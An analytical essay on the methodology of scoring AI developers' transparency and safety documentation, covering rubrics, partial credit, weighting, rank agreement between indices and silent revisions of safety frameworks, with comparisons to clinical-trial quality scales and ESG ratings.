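Report R gives the most information but scores zero because it doesn't explain how the testers sampled the answers. There is a case for being this strict, because a score of 60% on the best of five attempts means something different from 60% on a single attempt, and readers can't work out which it was from a long list of tools. But someone who wanted to know which developer described its methods most fully would rank R's developer first.

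Report Q's mark depends on whether the scorer thinks example prompts apply to the test, since the rubric asks for them only "if applicable". A scorer who thinks they apply finds three of six further elements, which is half rather than most, and awards 0.5, while one who thinks they don't apply finds three of five, which is most, and awards 1.

Careful scorers can also disagree on the score for test size. If the developer gave the number of questions but didn't say that they were only part of a longer test, a scorer who knows the full test will award 0.5, and one who doesn't will award 1.

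The paper gives two versions of the rule for a third criterion, which covers results under alternative test conditions. In the main text, clearly labelled figures earn full credit. The rubric in the appendix also requires the developer to say whether the highest score appears in the report and whether anyone checked the training data for the test's questions. A clear table of results with neither statement would earn 1 under the main text and 0.5 under the appendix.

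Other criteria are easier to agree on. Under one of them, a result shown only as an unlabelled bar in a chart earns 0.5, and a result with the number printed beside the bar earns 1.

### Three model reports and one set of marks

Reed and colleagues used the appendix rubric for their study of the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports. They chose companies that had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and took one report from each. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

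For each mark, the analysts recorded the relevant passages and wrote a short reason. After settling their disagreements, they sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the marks.

Reed and colleagues then pooled the reports by taking the best mark that any test in any report had earned on each criterion. The best mark was full credit on 8 of the 23 criteria, partial credit on another 8, and no credit on the remaining 7. Those 7 included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and saying what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

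The study did not turn the pooled row into a percentage. The result depends on what a partial mark is worth:

| Value of a partial mark | Points (of 23) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 52% |
| 1 | 16 | 70% |

A journalist could accurately report either that the best practice of three leading developers fully meets about a third of the standard, or that it at least partly meets more than two-thirds. The row also overstates the developers' performance, because no single test did this well. The best-reported test in the Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

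The effect of a disputed mark on the total also depends on the scoring rule. If another team raised two of the eight partial marks to full marks, the pooled score would rise from 35% to 43% when only full marks count, and from 52% to 57% when partial marks earn half credit. It would stay at 70% if partial marks counted as met. Under that last rule, scorers would only have to agree on whether a report had reached the minimum for a partial mark.

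The difference between half and full credit can matter a great deal to a reader. The o3 report gives results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. It states the question format, in which the model had to choose a single answer. For full credit, a developer must also point out any departure from the method that the test's designers recommend.

On the single-answer version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned that it had departed from that method. But the example shows that a reader who knows only the answer format can draw the wrong conclusion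 from a score.

### The case for yes/no items

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives no partial credit, so it doesn't need a value for a partial mark. This makes a total of 41 easy to interpret. Scorers judge each item against one threshold instead of two, though the designers still have to decide where to set it.

Bommasani and colleagues recall that the 2023 scorers were generous and set a low bar on many items. They suggest that later editions might round down answers that would otherwise earn half a point. In the pooled row from the STREAM study, rounding up instead of down would double the score, even with the same disclosures. Scorers also have to apply the same standard to every company. Wan and colleagues note that a few of the 2025 marks changed late in the process because the team standardised how it applied the criteria across companies.

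Yes/no items also hide some improvements. If an item requires a full account of safeguards, a developer that goes from saying nothing to giving a rough account gets no credit for the change. If a rough account is enough, expanding it into a full one doesn't raise the score.

Partial marks can make totals more consistent between scorers, even though they give scorers more to disagree about. Suppose two scorers disagree on 10 of 100 yes/no items, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either of them. The difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 points. Now suppose the items allow half marks, and the scorers disagree on 10 items over whether to give zero or half a mark and on another 10 over whether to give half or a full mark. Each disagreement is worth only half a point, so the standard deviation falls to √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2 points, although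 raw agreement also falls, from 90% to 80%.

A designer can keep the simplicity of yes/no marks and lose less information by scoring each element separately, as in the last column of the table for reports P, Q and R. But this implicitly weights each criterion by its number of elements, so a criterion with ten elements would count five times as much as one with two unless the designer corrected for it.

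### Items that do not apply

At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply to any one test. Three concern grading by people and three grading by a model, and a multiple-choice test needs neither set. Another three apply only if the report compares the model with people, and two apply only if it does not. This gives four possible denominators:

| Type of test | With a human comparison | Without one |
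|---|---|---|
| Graded by people or by a model | 23 | 22 |
| Multiple choice | 20 | 19 |

In the study by Reed and colleagues, two evaluations from the o3 report were scored against the criteria that applied to each. ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, at least partly met 11 of 20 (55%), and a set of long-form questions on biological risk at least partly met 8 of 22 (36%). Dividing both counts by 28 instead would give 39% and 29%, narrowing the gap from 19 percentage points to 11.

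The highest-scoring test in the Claude 4 report also met 11 criteria, but out of 23, which is 48%. It scores seven points lower than ProtocolQA because three more criteria, all about grading, applied to it. But OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended answers, which have to be graded, so under STREAM's rule those three criteria would seem to apply to ProtocolQA too. If they did, and OpenAI's report met none of them, ProtocolQA would also score 48%.

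The denominator can shrink when a developer leaves something out. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so two criteria replaced the three on human comparisons. Reed and colleagues found published human scores and added them to the report's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The missing comparison was therefore important, but leaving it out reduced the number of criteria by one. The two replacement criteria limit this advantage because they require the developer to explain the omission and offer another point of reference.

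A fixed denominator can lower a company's score because of items that don't apply to it. According to Bommasani and colleagues, several companies asked for certain items in the 2024 Transparency Index to be treated as not applicable to their business, but its yes/no scoring didn't allow this. If 10 of 100 items don't apply to a company and earn it no points, it can score at most 90%. Removing those items from the denominator would be fairer, but it would give companies a reason to argue that awkward items don't apply to them.

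Some conditions are also hard for outsiders to check. STREAM calls for certain disclosures only where relevant, such as any feature of recruitment that could have biased a human comparison. McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has left out such a fact, so the omission may not affect the score.

### Weights that reverse an order

The AI Transparency Atlas gives its most heavily weighted section 25 points and its lightest 4. Two reports that fully cover the same number of sections and omit the rest can therefore get different totals. Mamirov and colleagues publish every weight, so anyone can test how the weights affect a total.

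| Section | Weight | Listed rows | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 15 | 9 | Full | None |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 3 | Full | None |
| Model data | 15 | 3 | Full | None |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 3 | None | None |
| Intended use | 10 | 3 | Full | None |
| Critical risk | 20 | 5 | None | Full |
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 9 | None | Full |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | 1 | None | Full |
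| **Weighted total** | 100 | | **46** | **49** |
| **Rows met** | | 36 | **18** | **15** |

Report B scores higher than Report A on the Atlas weights, 49 to 46. If every row counted equally, A would score higher, 50% to 42%. A reader who wants to know about dangers will probably prefer B, and a company deciding whether the model suits its product may prefer A.

Mamirov and colleagues defend their weights by arguing that some disclosures matter more for safety and governance, and that equal weights hide serious gaps. As evidence of such gaps, they report how many points the 50 models lost on each row. The largest losses were on deceptive behaviour (148 points), hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact (124), and child safety (116).

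The size of those losses partly reflects the weights. Each of the three rows is worth 4 points, so the 50 models could lose up to 200 points on each row. Energy use is worth 1 point, so they could lose at most 50 points on it. Dividing each loss by the row's weight gives a fairer comparison. The loss on deceptive behaviour is the same as if 37 of the 50 models had disclosed nothing about it.

Some of the weights are hard to explain by importance for safety. The results of red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, are worth 1 point, the same as naming the model's developer. The model's architecture is worth 4 points, the same as its resistance to jailbreaks.

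Accounting researchers face a similar choice when they measure how fully companies follow disclosure rules. *Comparison of two methods for measuring compliance with IFRS mandatory disclosure requirements* (Tsalavoutas, Evans and Smith, 2010) compares two ways of scoring annual reports against the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The first weights every required item equally. The second scores each standard separately and then weights the standards equally, however many items each has.

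The two methods produced significantly different scores. Tsalavoutas and colleagues warn that studies of which companies comply best could reach different conclusions depending on the method, and they recommend using both.

*Measuring compliance with IFRS mandatory disclosure requirements* (Abdullah and Minhat) applied both methods to 225 listed Malaysian companies and found significantly lower totals when each standard had equal weight. Totals fall in this way when companies do worse on standards with few items than on those with many, because equal weight per standard makes each item in a short standard count for more. Equal weight per section would again put Report A ahead of Report B, because A has four complete sections out of eight and B has three.

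### How designers choose weights

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), which covers indices that rank countries, describes weights as essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. Most indices use equal weights, which may hide the lack of an agreed basis for choosing weights.

Experts can set weights by dividing a fixed number of points among the items, giving more to those they consider important. The OECD handbook says this works best with no more than 10 to 12 items, because people struggle to compare more than that at once. The Atlas has 36 rows, and the AI Accountability Lab's framework for training data summaries has 242 questions. A panel could weight the Atlas in two steps, first dividing 100 points among its eight sections and then each section's points among its rows. Different panels might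 still choose different weights. For example, copyright lawyers would probably give training data more weight than biosecurity experts would.

Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Some look for groups of items that rise and fall together, and cannot produce weights if the items are unrelated. Another, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that suit its own strengths. Applied to AI developers, this would address the complaint that an index favours somebody else's priorities. But in the method's simplest form, each developer could put all the weight on its best item, and any developer that led on at least one item would get a perfect score.

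Correlated items may also deserve lower weights, since two items that measure nearly the same thing count it twice. The handbook warns against lowering weights automatically. In one index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they may capture different aspects of how firms use technology. Similarly, a reader interested in the environment needs to know a developer's energy use as well as its training compute, even if companies tend to disclose the two together.

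Even a designer who knows exactly how important each item should be may find no weights that achieve it. *Ratings and Rankings* found that, in most of the existing indices it examined, correlations between items meant that no choice of weights would give the items the importance their developers had stated. In the extreme case where every company discloses either both compute and energy use or neither, the two items relate to the total in exactly the same way, so giving one three times the weight of the other does not change how companies rank.

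### Testing how much the choices matter

Because no single set of weights is the correct one, the OECD handbook recommends recalculating the index under other reasonable choices. Uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertainty in the data, items, weights and formula affects the final scores, and sensitivity analysis estimates how much each source contributes. The result is usually a range of possible ranks for each country instead of a single rank.

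A small change in the weights reverses Report B's lead over Report A. Moving two points from critical risk to model details puts A ahead by 48 to 47. In a blend of the Atlas weights and equal weights for all 36 rows, B leads only if the Atlas weights make up at least 74% of the blend. An index that published such figures would show readers that the order of these two reports depends on a close judgement about weights.

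The same can be done with real scores. In the 2023 Transparency Index, the average of all 13 dimensions puts Llama 2 first and BLOOMZ second. Leaving out one dimension at a time and averaging the other 12 gives these results:

- Without mitigations, BLOOMZ moves narrowly into first place.
- Without labour, BLOOMZ falls behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and into a near-tie for third with Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2.
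- Without capabilities, risks, mitigations or usage policy, Stable Diffusion 2 overtakes GPT-4.
- Google, Anthropic, Cohere and Amazon keep their places whichever dimension goes.

So the 2023 scores firmly support Amazon's last place, but their support for the order of the top four is much weaker. This check varied only one kind of choice. A fuller analysis would also vary the weights and the treatment of borderline items, and include disagreements between scorers.

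A ranking that passes all these tests could still measure the wrong thing. The handbook says that a robust index is not necessarily a sensible one and that the concept behind the index matters most.

### Items that nothing can offset

Weights determine how much one item can make up for another in the total. If information about jailbreaks is worth 4 points and the model's release date is worth 0.5, a developer can make up for saying nothing about jailbreaks by disclosing eight items worth as little as the release date. The OECD handbook recommends other methods when a designer thinks such trade-offs are unacceptable, for example when economic growth should not make up for environmental damage.

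The simplest approach is to make some items compulsory. STREAM requires every applicable criterion, and none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined meets that standard. A hypothetical report combining the best features of all three would also fall short, since it would fully meet only 8 of 23 criteria. The rule makes clear what outside experts need, but it cannot show which of several inadequate reports is the most useful.

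A designer could instead require a few items and give a total only to reports that satisfy them. If the Atlas required developers to report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Report A would get no total and Report B would keep its 49 points. If it required a description of the training data, B would get no total and A would keep its 46. Choosing the required items is as much a value judgement as choosing weights, but readers can see and dispute it more easily.

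Required items also increase the effect of scoring errors. Suppose a report satisfies all 23 required items, and a scorer judges each one correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors. The report would receive 97% of the points on average, but it would fail about half the time, because the chance of the scorer marking all 23 items correctly is 0.97²³, or about 50%.

With five required items, the chance of wrongly failing the report drops to about 14%. A second scorer could check every failure before publication. Designers can lower the risk further by requiring facts that scorers rarely disagree about, such as which version of the model the developer tested.

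## What happens when several scores rate the same thing

If two scores measure the same concept, they should mostly rank the same documents or companies highest. Medical researchers have tested this longest, because by the 1990s they had dozens of ways to rate a clinical trial and no agreement on which to use.

### Twenty-five scales and seventeen trials

*Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) cites a 1995 survey that found 25 scales and nine checklists, with three to 57 items each, for judging randomised trials. Reviewers used such scales to pick out the good trials and gave their results more weight.

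In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues tested whether a reviewer's choice of scale mattered. They took 17 trials that compared standard heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, with a newer form, low-molecular-weight heparin. They scored the trials on 25 scales, used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality, and pooled the results within each group.

The measure of the drug's effect was relative risk, the risk of a deep vein clot on the newer drug divided by the risk on the standard one. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. Among trials rated high quality, it ranged from 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90) on one scale to 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21) on another. A reviewer using the first scale would report that good trials show the newer drug preventing more than a third of clots, while a reviewer using the second would report no clear benefit.

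| Scales | Trials rated high quality | Trials rated low quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Little or no advantage for the newer drug | Clear advantage |
| 7 | Clear advantage | No clear advantage |
| 12 | Similar effect to the low-quality trials | Similar effect to the high-quality trials |

With only seventeen trials, any split, even a random one, would produce two groups with somewhat different results, so the six scales and the seven in the table may not measure opposite things. But the scales were supposed to do better than a random split, and a reviewer could have found a scale to support whichever answer they wanted.

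Jüni and colleagues also found no significant association between a trial's total score and its result. They then tested three features separately. Whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment and how the investigators handled patients who dropped out made no significant difference. But when the people checking for clots knew which drug a patient had received, trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average. That estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1% to 57%, and three tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. If the effect is real, the total scores had hidden it, as Greenland had warned they could.

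*Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews*, a study of reviews behind cancer guidelines, also found that results depended on the scale. In head and neck cancer, the number of treatment comparisons from high-quality trials was 2 on the three-item version of the Jadad scale and 14 on the six-item version. For colon cancer, the count ranged from 0 to 9. All the scales in the study had published evidence of reliability and validity.

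### Cochrane and AMSTAR 2 give up the total

Pacheco and Riera (2025), in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, quote Cochrane's first guidance, from 1994, which warned that complex scoring took longer, had not proved more reliable, and made reviewers more likely to confuse good reporting with a good trial. Many of Cochrane's review groups used numerical scores anyway. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) found that 41 of the 50 groups it examined recommended judging separate components, while nine still recommended a scale. All 41 told reviewers to check whether staff could foresee the next participant's treatment assignment, but only two of the nine did.

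*Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing the risk of bias* describes how Cochrane had begun work on a common replacement in 2005. The tool, introduced in 2008, has separate ratings and no total. Reviewers give reasons for each rating and quote the trial report where they can. Higgins and colleagues say that Cochrane "emphatically" discourages summary scores, because nobody can justify the weights and readers cannot tell from a summary score how a trial did on each point.

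Dropping the total did not make reviewers agree on the separate judgements. Pacheco and Riera recount that Cochrane responded in 2019 with a more elaborate tool, which guides reviewers through detailed questions. At a workshop on that tool, the audience could not agree on how to approach the first domain after two hours of discussion. In 2025, another group published a simpler instrument that resembles the 2008 version. Separate judgements do at least let a reader see which point reviewers differ on.

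AMSTAR 2, a tool for appraising systematic reviews rather than trials, gives an overall rating but no total score. Many people had added up the items of the original AMSTAR, which its website made easy. In *AMSTAR 2*, Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017) "strongly recommend" against combining the items into a score, because a total can hide a serious weakness. They chose seven of the 16 items as critical, including a thorough literature search and a plan registered in advance. A review with one critical flaw is rated low confidence, and a review with two or more is rated critically low.

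The ratings can rank reviews in the opposite order from a count of satisfied items. A review that satisfies every item except the literature search meets 15 of 16 but is rated low, while one that satisfies only the seven critical items is rated moderate. Shea and colleagues do allow appraisers to lower the rating of a review with many minor weaknesses. They also allow them to change the list of critical items to suit the topic, so two teams that start with different lists can rate the same review differently.

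### Why agencies disagree about the same company

Financial firms sell investors environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which assess how well companies behave in those areas. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, the correlation is about 0.99.

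If the ratings follow a normal distribution, two agencies whose ratings have a correlation of 0.54 put a random pair of companies in the same order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average at another. The agencies agreed most about the environment (average correlation 0.53) and least about governance (0.30).

Berg and colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. They collected all 709 indicators behind the six ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and labour practices. For each agency, they estimated a formula that reproduced its ratings from its category scores. With the formulas in hand, they could split the differences between agencies into three parts:

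- Scope, when one agency counts something that another ignores, such as lobbying, accounted for 38%.
- Measurement, when two agencies judge the same thing by different indicators, accounted for 56%. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- Weights accounted for 6%.

The split between scope and measurement depends on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope, because no two agencies use the same indicators. But they got similar results with categories drawn up by an accounting standards body, and again with data from 2017. For anyone designing an index, the more useful finding is the small share of disagreement that came from weights. Designers argue about weights a great deal, but giving every agency the same weights would have removed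 very little of this disagreement.

Some of the measurement differences came from what Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An analyst who already thinks well of a company may read doubtful evidence generously.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find some signal in noisy ESG scores, especially in how they relate to stock returns. If the six ratings were independent readings of one quality, their average would have a reliability of about 0.88, by the usual formula for averaging tests. But the ratings differ in scope, which undermines that assumption and makes it unclear what their average measures. Berg, Jay and colleagues also oppose forcing all agencies onto one standard, which would raise agreement by locking in an imperfect measure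 and make that measure easier for companies to manipulate.

### xAI's 14 and 80

In December 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index and about 80% on the AI Transparency Atlas by Mamirov and colleagues.

Some of the 66-point gap comes from a difference between the scales. Anthropic and Meta also scored about 80% on the Atlas but 46 and 31 points on the Transparency Index, so the Atlas gives higher scores overall. The disagreement about order still needs explaining. The Transparency Index puts Anthropic 32 points ahead of xAI, while the Atlas puts them roughly level.

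The two projects used different documents. The Transparency Index scored Grok 3, and Wan and colleagues finalised all its scores before October 2025. Mamirov and colleagues looked at newer material, including documentation for Grok 4.1. A company can disclose more about a new model than an old one, but this cannot fully explain the difference in scores, because Grok 3 also has full marks on the Atlas website for describing its training dataset.

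Scope probably matters more. On the Atlas, training data, hardware, software and energy are together worth 20 points, so a developer could disclose nothing about them and still score 80%. Withholding the same information would lower the score far more on the Transparency Index, where about a third of the items concern what went into the model. Mamirov and colleagues describe the Grok 4.1 documentation as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which carry heavy weight on the Atlas.

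The two instruments also score the same facts differently. Stanford CRFM reports that xAI earned no points for basic information about its model. One item in that group covers input and output types, size, components and architecture together, and is scored 0 or 1. A developer that describes the inputs and outputs but doesn't disclose the model's size can therefore lose the whole point. The Atlas scores inputs, outputs and architecture in separate rows worth 8 points in total, and has no row for size.

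Reweighting the Transparency Index's three main divisions cannot close the gap alone. Even if all 14 of xAI's points fell in the smallest division, which has 30 items, xAI would score 47% there, and no weighting of the three could raise its total above that.

The remaining possibility is that the scorers differ in leniency. A language model as lenient as Qwen3-Max was on PRISMA would give a score of about 57 where the true score is 14. The Atlas's error rate is unknown, so leniency could account for most of the gap or very little of it.

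Researchers could settle this by having both people and language models score the same set of documents about Grok 3 against both checklists. The checklists would be the cause if the people gave xAI a high mark on the Atlas checklist, and the scorers would be the cause if only the language models did.

The Future of Life Institute reached a third result at around the same time in its AI Safety Index. The Winter 2025 edition ranked xAI fourth of eight companies, with a D. By Summer 2026, xAI had dropped to seventh of nine and received a failing grade.

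### Eight companies on two indices

The Transparency Index and the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index have eight companies in common. Their orders are similar:

| Company | Transparency Index score | Rank | AI Safety Index score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 |
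| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

The squared differences here sum to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79. Neither index publishes this figure, which is recalculated from their scores. Two unrelated rankings of eight companies would match or oppose each other at least this strongly only about 3% of the time. The estimate is still imprecise because there are so few companies, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.96.

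Nearly all the agreement comes from both indices placing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other five companies. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.2. DeepSeek, having published a good deal about how it built its model, ranks first of the five on transparency but fourth on safety. The overall correlation is also sensitive to one-point changes in score. DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta on the Transparency Index is well within scorer error, and reversing it would raise the overall correlation to 0.86.

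The 0.79 could arise because careful companies are also open ones, in which case both indices measure something real. It could also arise because both indices depend on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that says little loses marks on both.

Cooperation with the scorers may add to the overlap. Four of these eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and they took the first four places. Answering earns a little credit and gives the reviewers more information. Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index, but Anthropic came first among the eight without writing one.

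A survey is not independent evidence either, because the company describes itself. Higgins and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked 104 trial investigators who in their trials had not known which treatments patients received. Of the investigators, 43% said the data analysts had not known, but only 3% of their published articles reported this. Higgins and colleagues think the answers were too favourable to be true and recommend open questions, which do not suggest the right answer.

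The domain grades offer a rough way to tell the two readings apart. If the overlap were only about disclosure, the Transparency Index should agree best with the information sharing domain and less with domains that rely on outside tests. Ranking the eight companies by their letter grades gives these correlations with the Transparency Index, again recalculated:

| AI Safety Index domain | Rank correlation |
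|---|---|
| Current harms | 0.91 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.83 |
| Existential safety | 0.82 |
| Information sharing | 0.75 |
| Risk assessment | 0.73 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.71 |

The correlation is highest for current harms, where four of the nine indicators are benchmark results that outsiders can produce without the company's help. This counts somewhat against the idea that the two indices agree only because they draw on the same documents. But with eight companies, the difference between 0.91 and 0.75 could easily be chance. It is also odd for a measure of openness to track every aspect of safety about equally well. If reviewers' general opinion of a company influenced all their grades, as in the rater effect in ESG ratings, that would produce this pattern. So would differences in company wealth, since a large company can afford both more safety staff and more people to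 write documentation. The correlation shows that both indices separate the same three companies from the rest, but not which of the traits those companies share is responsible.

### The same index in different years

The Transparency Index's mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same.

Another part of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The 2025 edition added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, whose scores average 21.5. Without them, the 2025 mean is 49, which roughly halves the fall from the 2024 mean of 58. The comparison is still not fair, because the 2024 mean includes five companies that the 2025 edition did not score.

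The nine companies' scores also moved in different directions. IBM and Writer gained, while Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. A harder test should lower most scores by about the same amount, so differences this large suggest that something else changed too. It may have been the companies' openness, the effort they put into their reports, or how well the new items suited them.

The order changed even more over the longer run. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but sixth and fifth in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. The rank correlation between the two years, recalculated from the published positions, is −0.66, so these companies tended to rank low in 2025 if they had ranked high in 2023. Wan and colleagues believe that Meta became more secretive and AI21 Labs more open. They may be right, but a reader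 who has only the totals cannot separate such changes from the effect of changing the questions. The team could make the next change of questions easier to interpret by scoring one edition against both the old and new lists.

The AI Safety Index has changed its indicators less. Of the 37 in the Summer 2026 edition, 35 came from the previous edition. The two new ones, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, are both in the current harms domain, so new indicators cannot explain a grade change in any other domain. Grades can also change because reviewers may not weigh the indicators the same way every time.

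### When the scored document changes

A score can also go out of date because the company rewrites the document. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied such revisions in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu collected every retrievable public version from 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what would trigger the action or how binding the commitment was.

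For eight of the pairs, which contain 392 material changes, the developer had published some account of what it changed. The accounts did not mention 118 of the changes (30%), even in general terms. For another 134, they mentioned the general topic but not what had changed or in which direction. Someone who read only the accounts would therefore not have learned about 64% of the changes.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the stricter count, developers' accounts did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For instance, Google DeepMind's framework once tied a threshold for AI research ability to a doubling of past rates of progress. The next version dropped the number, and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

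The 30% figure is more reliable than the stricter 64% figure. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases, so no second person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well about which changes were material. They agreed much less about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part, and the 64% figure depends on that distinction.

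Developers sometimes change a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with different text at the same address or under the same version label, and two of these included material changes. Two scorers who downloaded a framework a month apart could therefore be reading different documents, and an analyst would count the resulting difference in their marks as scorer error.

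Several published scores apply to framework versions that companies have since revised. After SaferAI published its 2025 ratings, Meta made 81 material changes to its framework in 2026 and Microsoft made 21. xAI made 44 material changes to its framework in June 2026 without publishing an account of them. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 index on June 3, so anyone using the index's grade for xAI's safety framework needs to check which version the reviewers read.

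Zhu left out model cards and system cards because they report on a model at one point in time. Developers may revise them less often than policies, or more openly, but we can't tell from the framework figures. Zhu advises anyone who scores a framework to state the version and score it again after a revision, and the same precaution applies to cards. An index could also keep a copy of each file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the text. A later scorer who got a different result could then check first whether the document had changed.

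## Whether scores match the quality of the underlying work

Testing the criterion validity of a documentation score requires independent evidence of what a developer did. Medical researchers can often get such evidence, because a clinical trial leaves a protocol (the plan its investigators wrote beforehand), data files and people who remember running it. Several teams have compared these with the published papers. Accounting researchers have checked disclosure scores against investors' behaviour. Much less evidence of either kind exists for AI developers.

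### Trial papers and trial protocols

*Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) examined trials by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of cancer researchers in the United States and Canada. Since its founding in 1968, the group had completed or stopped 59 late-stage randomised trials and published 56 of them, in 58 papers. Soares and colleagues looked for the same features in each paper and in its protocol, and the group's statistical office then checked the data.

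| Feature | Trials that had it | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could not foresee the next patient's treatment | 100% | 41% |
| Analysis kept every patient in the group that chance had assigned | 83% | 69% |
| Investigators calculated the number of patients needed | 76% | 16% |
| Clearly defined outcomes | 76% | 10% |
| Accepted risks of false positives and false negatives set in advance | 74% | 10% |
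| Account of patients who dropped out | 91% | 91% |

A checklist of these six features would give the average paper 2.4 points out of 6, while the average trial deserved 5. The first feature would also be useless for telling good trials from bad ones, because it would split the papers 24 to 34 even though every trial had met the standard.

Nine papers reported a sample size calculation, and 49 did not mention one. If all nine reports were true, 35 of the 49 trials with no reported calculation (71%) had still done one, so a scorer who assumed that unreported calculations were never done would have been wrong about most of those trials.

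These trials were unusually well run. The group and the National Cancer Institute had to approve each protocol before the trial could start. Soares and colleagues, two of whom worked in the group's statistical unit, acknowledge that the sample may not represent trials in general. Handoll (2004) replied to the study in a letter, *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, agreeing that reporting and methods are different things but objecting that trial methods are not good in every discipline. Handoll wrote that an established and well-informed group is likely to design its trials well.

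An earlier study that Soares and colleagues cite reached the opposite conclusion. It compared publications on 63 breast cancer trials with information from the principal investigators and found that faulty reporting reflected faulty methods.

Both results could be right, because the meaning of an omission depends on how common good practice is. Suppose a share b of teams use some safeguard, a share r of those teams report it, and nobody claims it falsely. Among the papers that don't mention the safeguard, the share of teams that used it is

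b(1 − r) / (1 − br)

If r is 40% and 95% of teams use the safeguard, then 92% of the teams that don't report it use it anyway. If only 10% of teams use it, that figure falls to 6%. So in a network where everyone followed the same procedures, a team that didn't report a safeguard had probably still used it, but in a field where few people follow them, such a team probably didn't. For most items on AI checklists, nobody outside the companies knows b, the share of teams that use the safeguard.

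### Asking the investigators

Devereaux and colleagues (2004), in *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment*, covered a broader set of trials. They recorded what 105 papers reported about two safeguards and then contacted the authors, 98 of whom supplied data. The safeguards were concealment, which keeps staff from foreseeing the next patient's treatment, and blinding, which keeps people from knowing which treatment a patient is getting.

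| Safeguard | Papers that did not mention it | Share of those whose authors said they had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 55% | 96% |
| Blinding of patients | 26% | 20% |
| Blinding of health care providers | 64% | 65% |
| Blinding of data collectors | 84% | 65% |
| Blinding of people judging outcomes | 83% | 79% |
| Blinding of data analysts | 96% | 50% |

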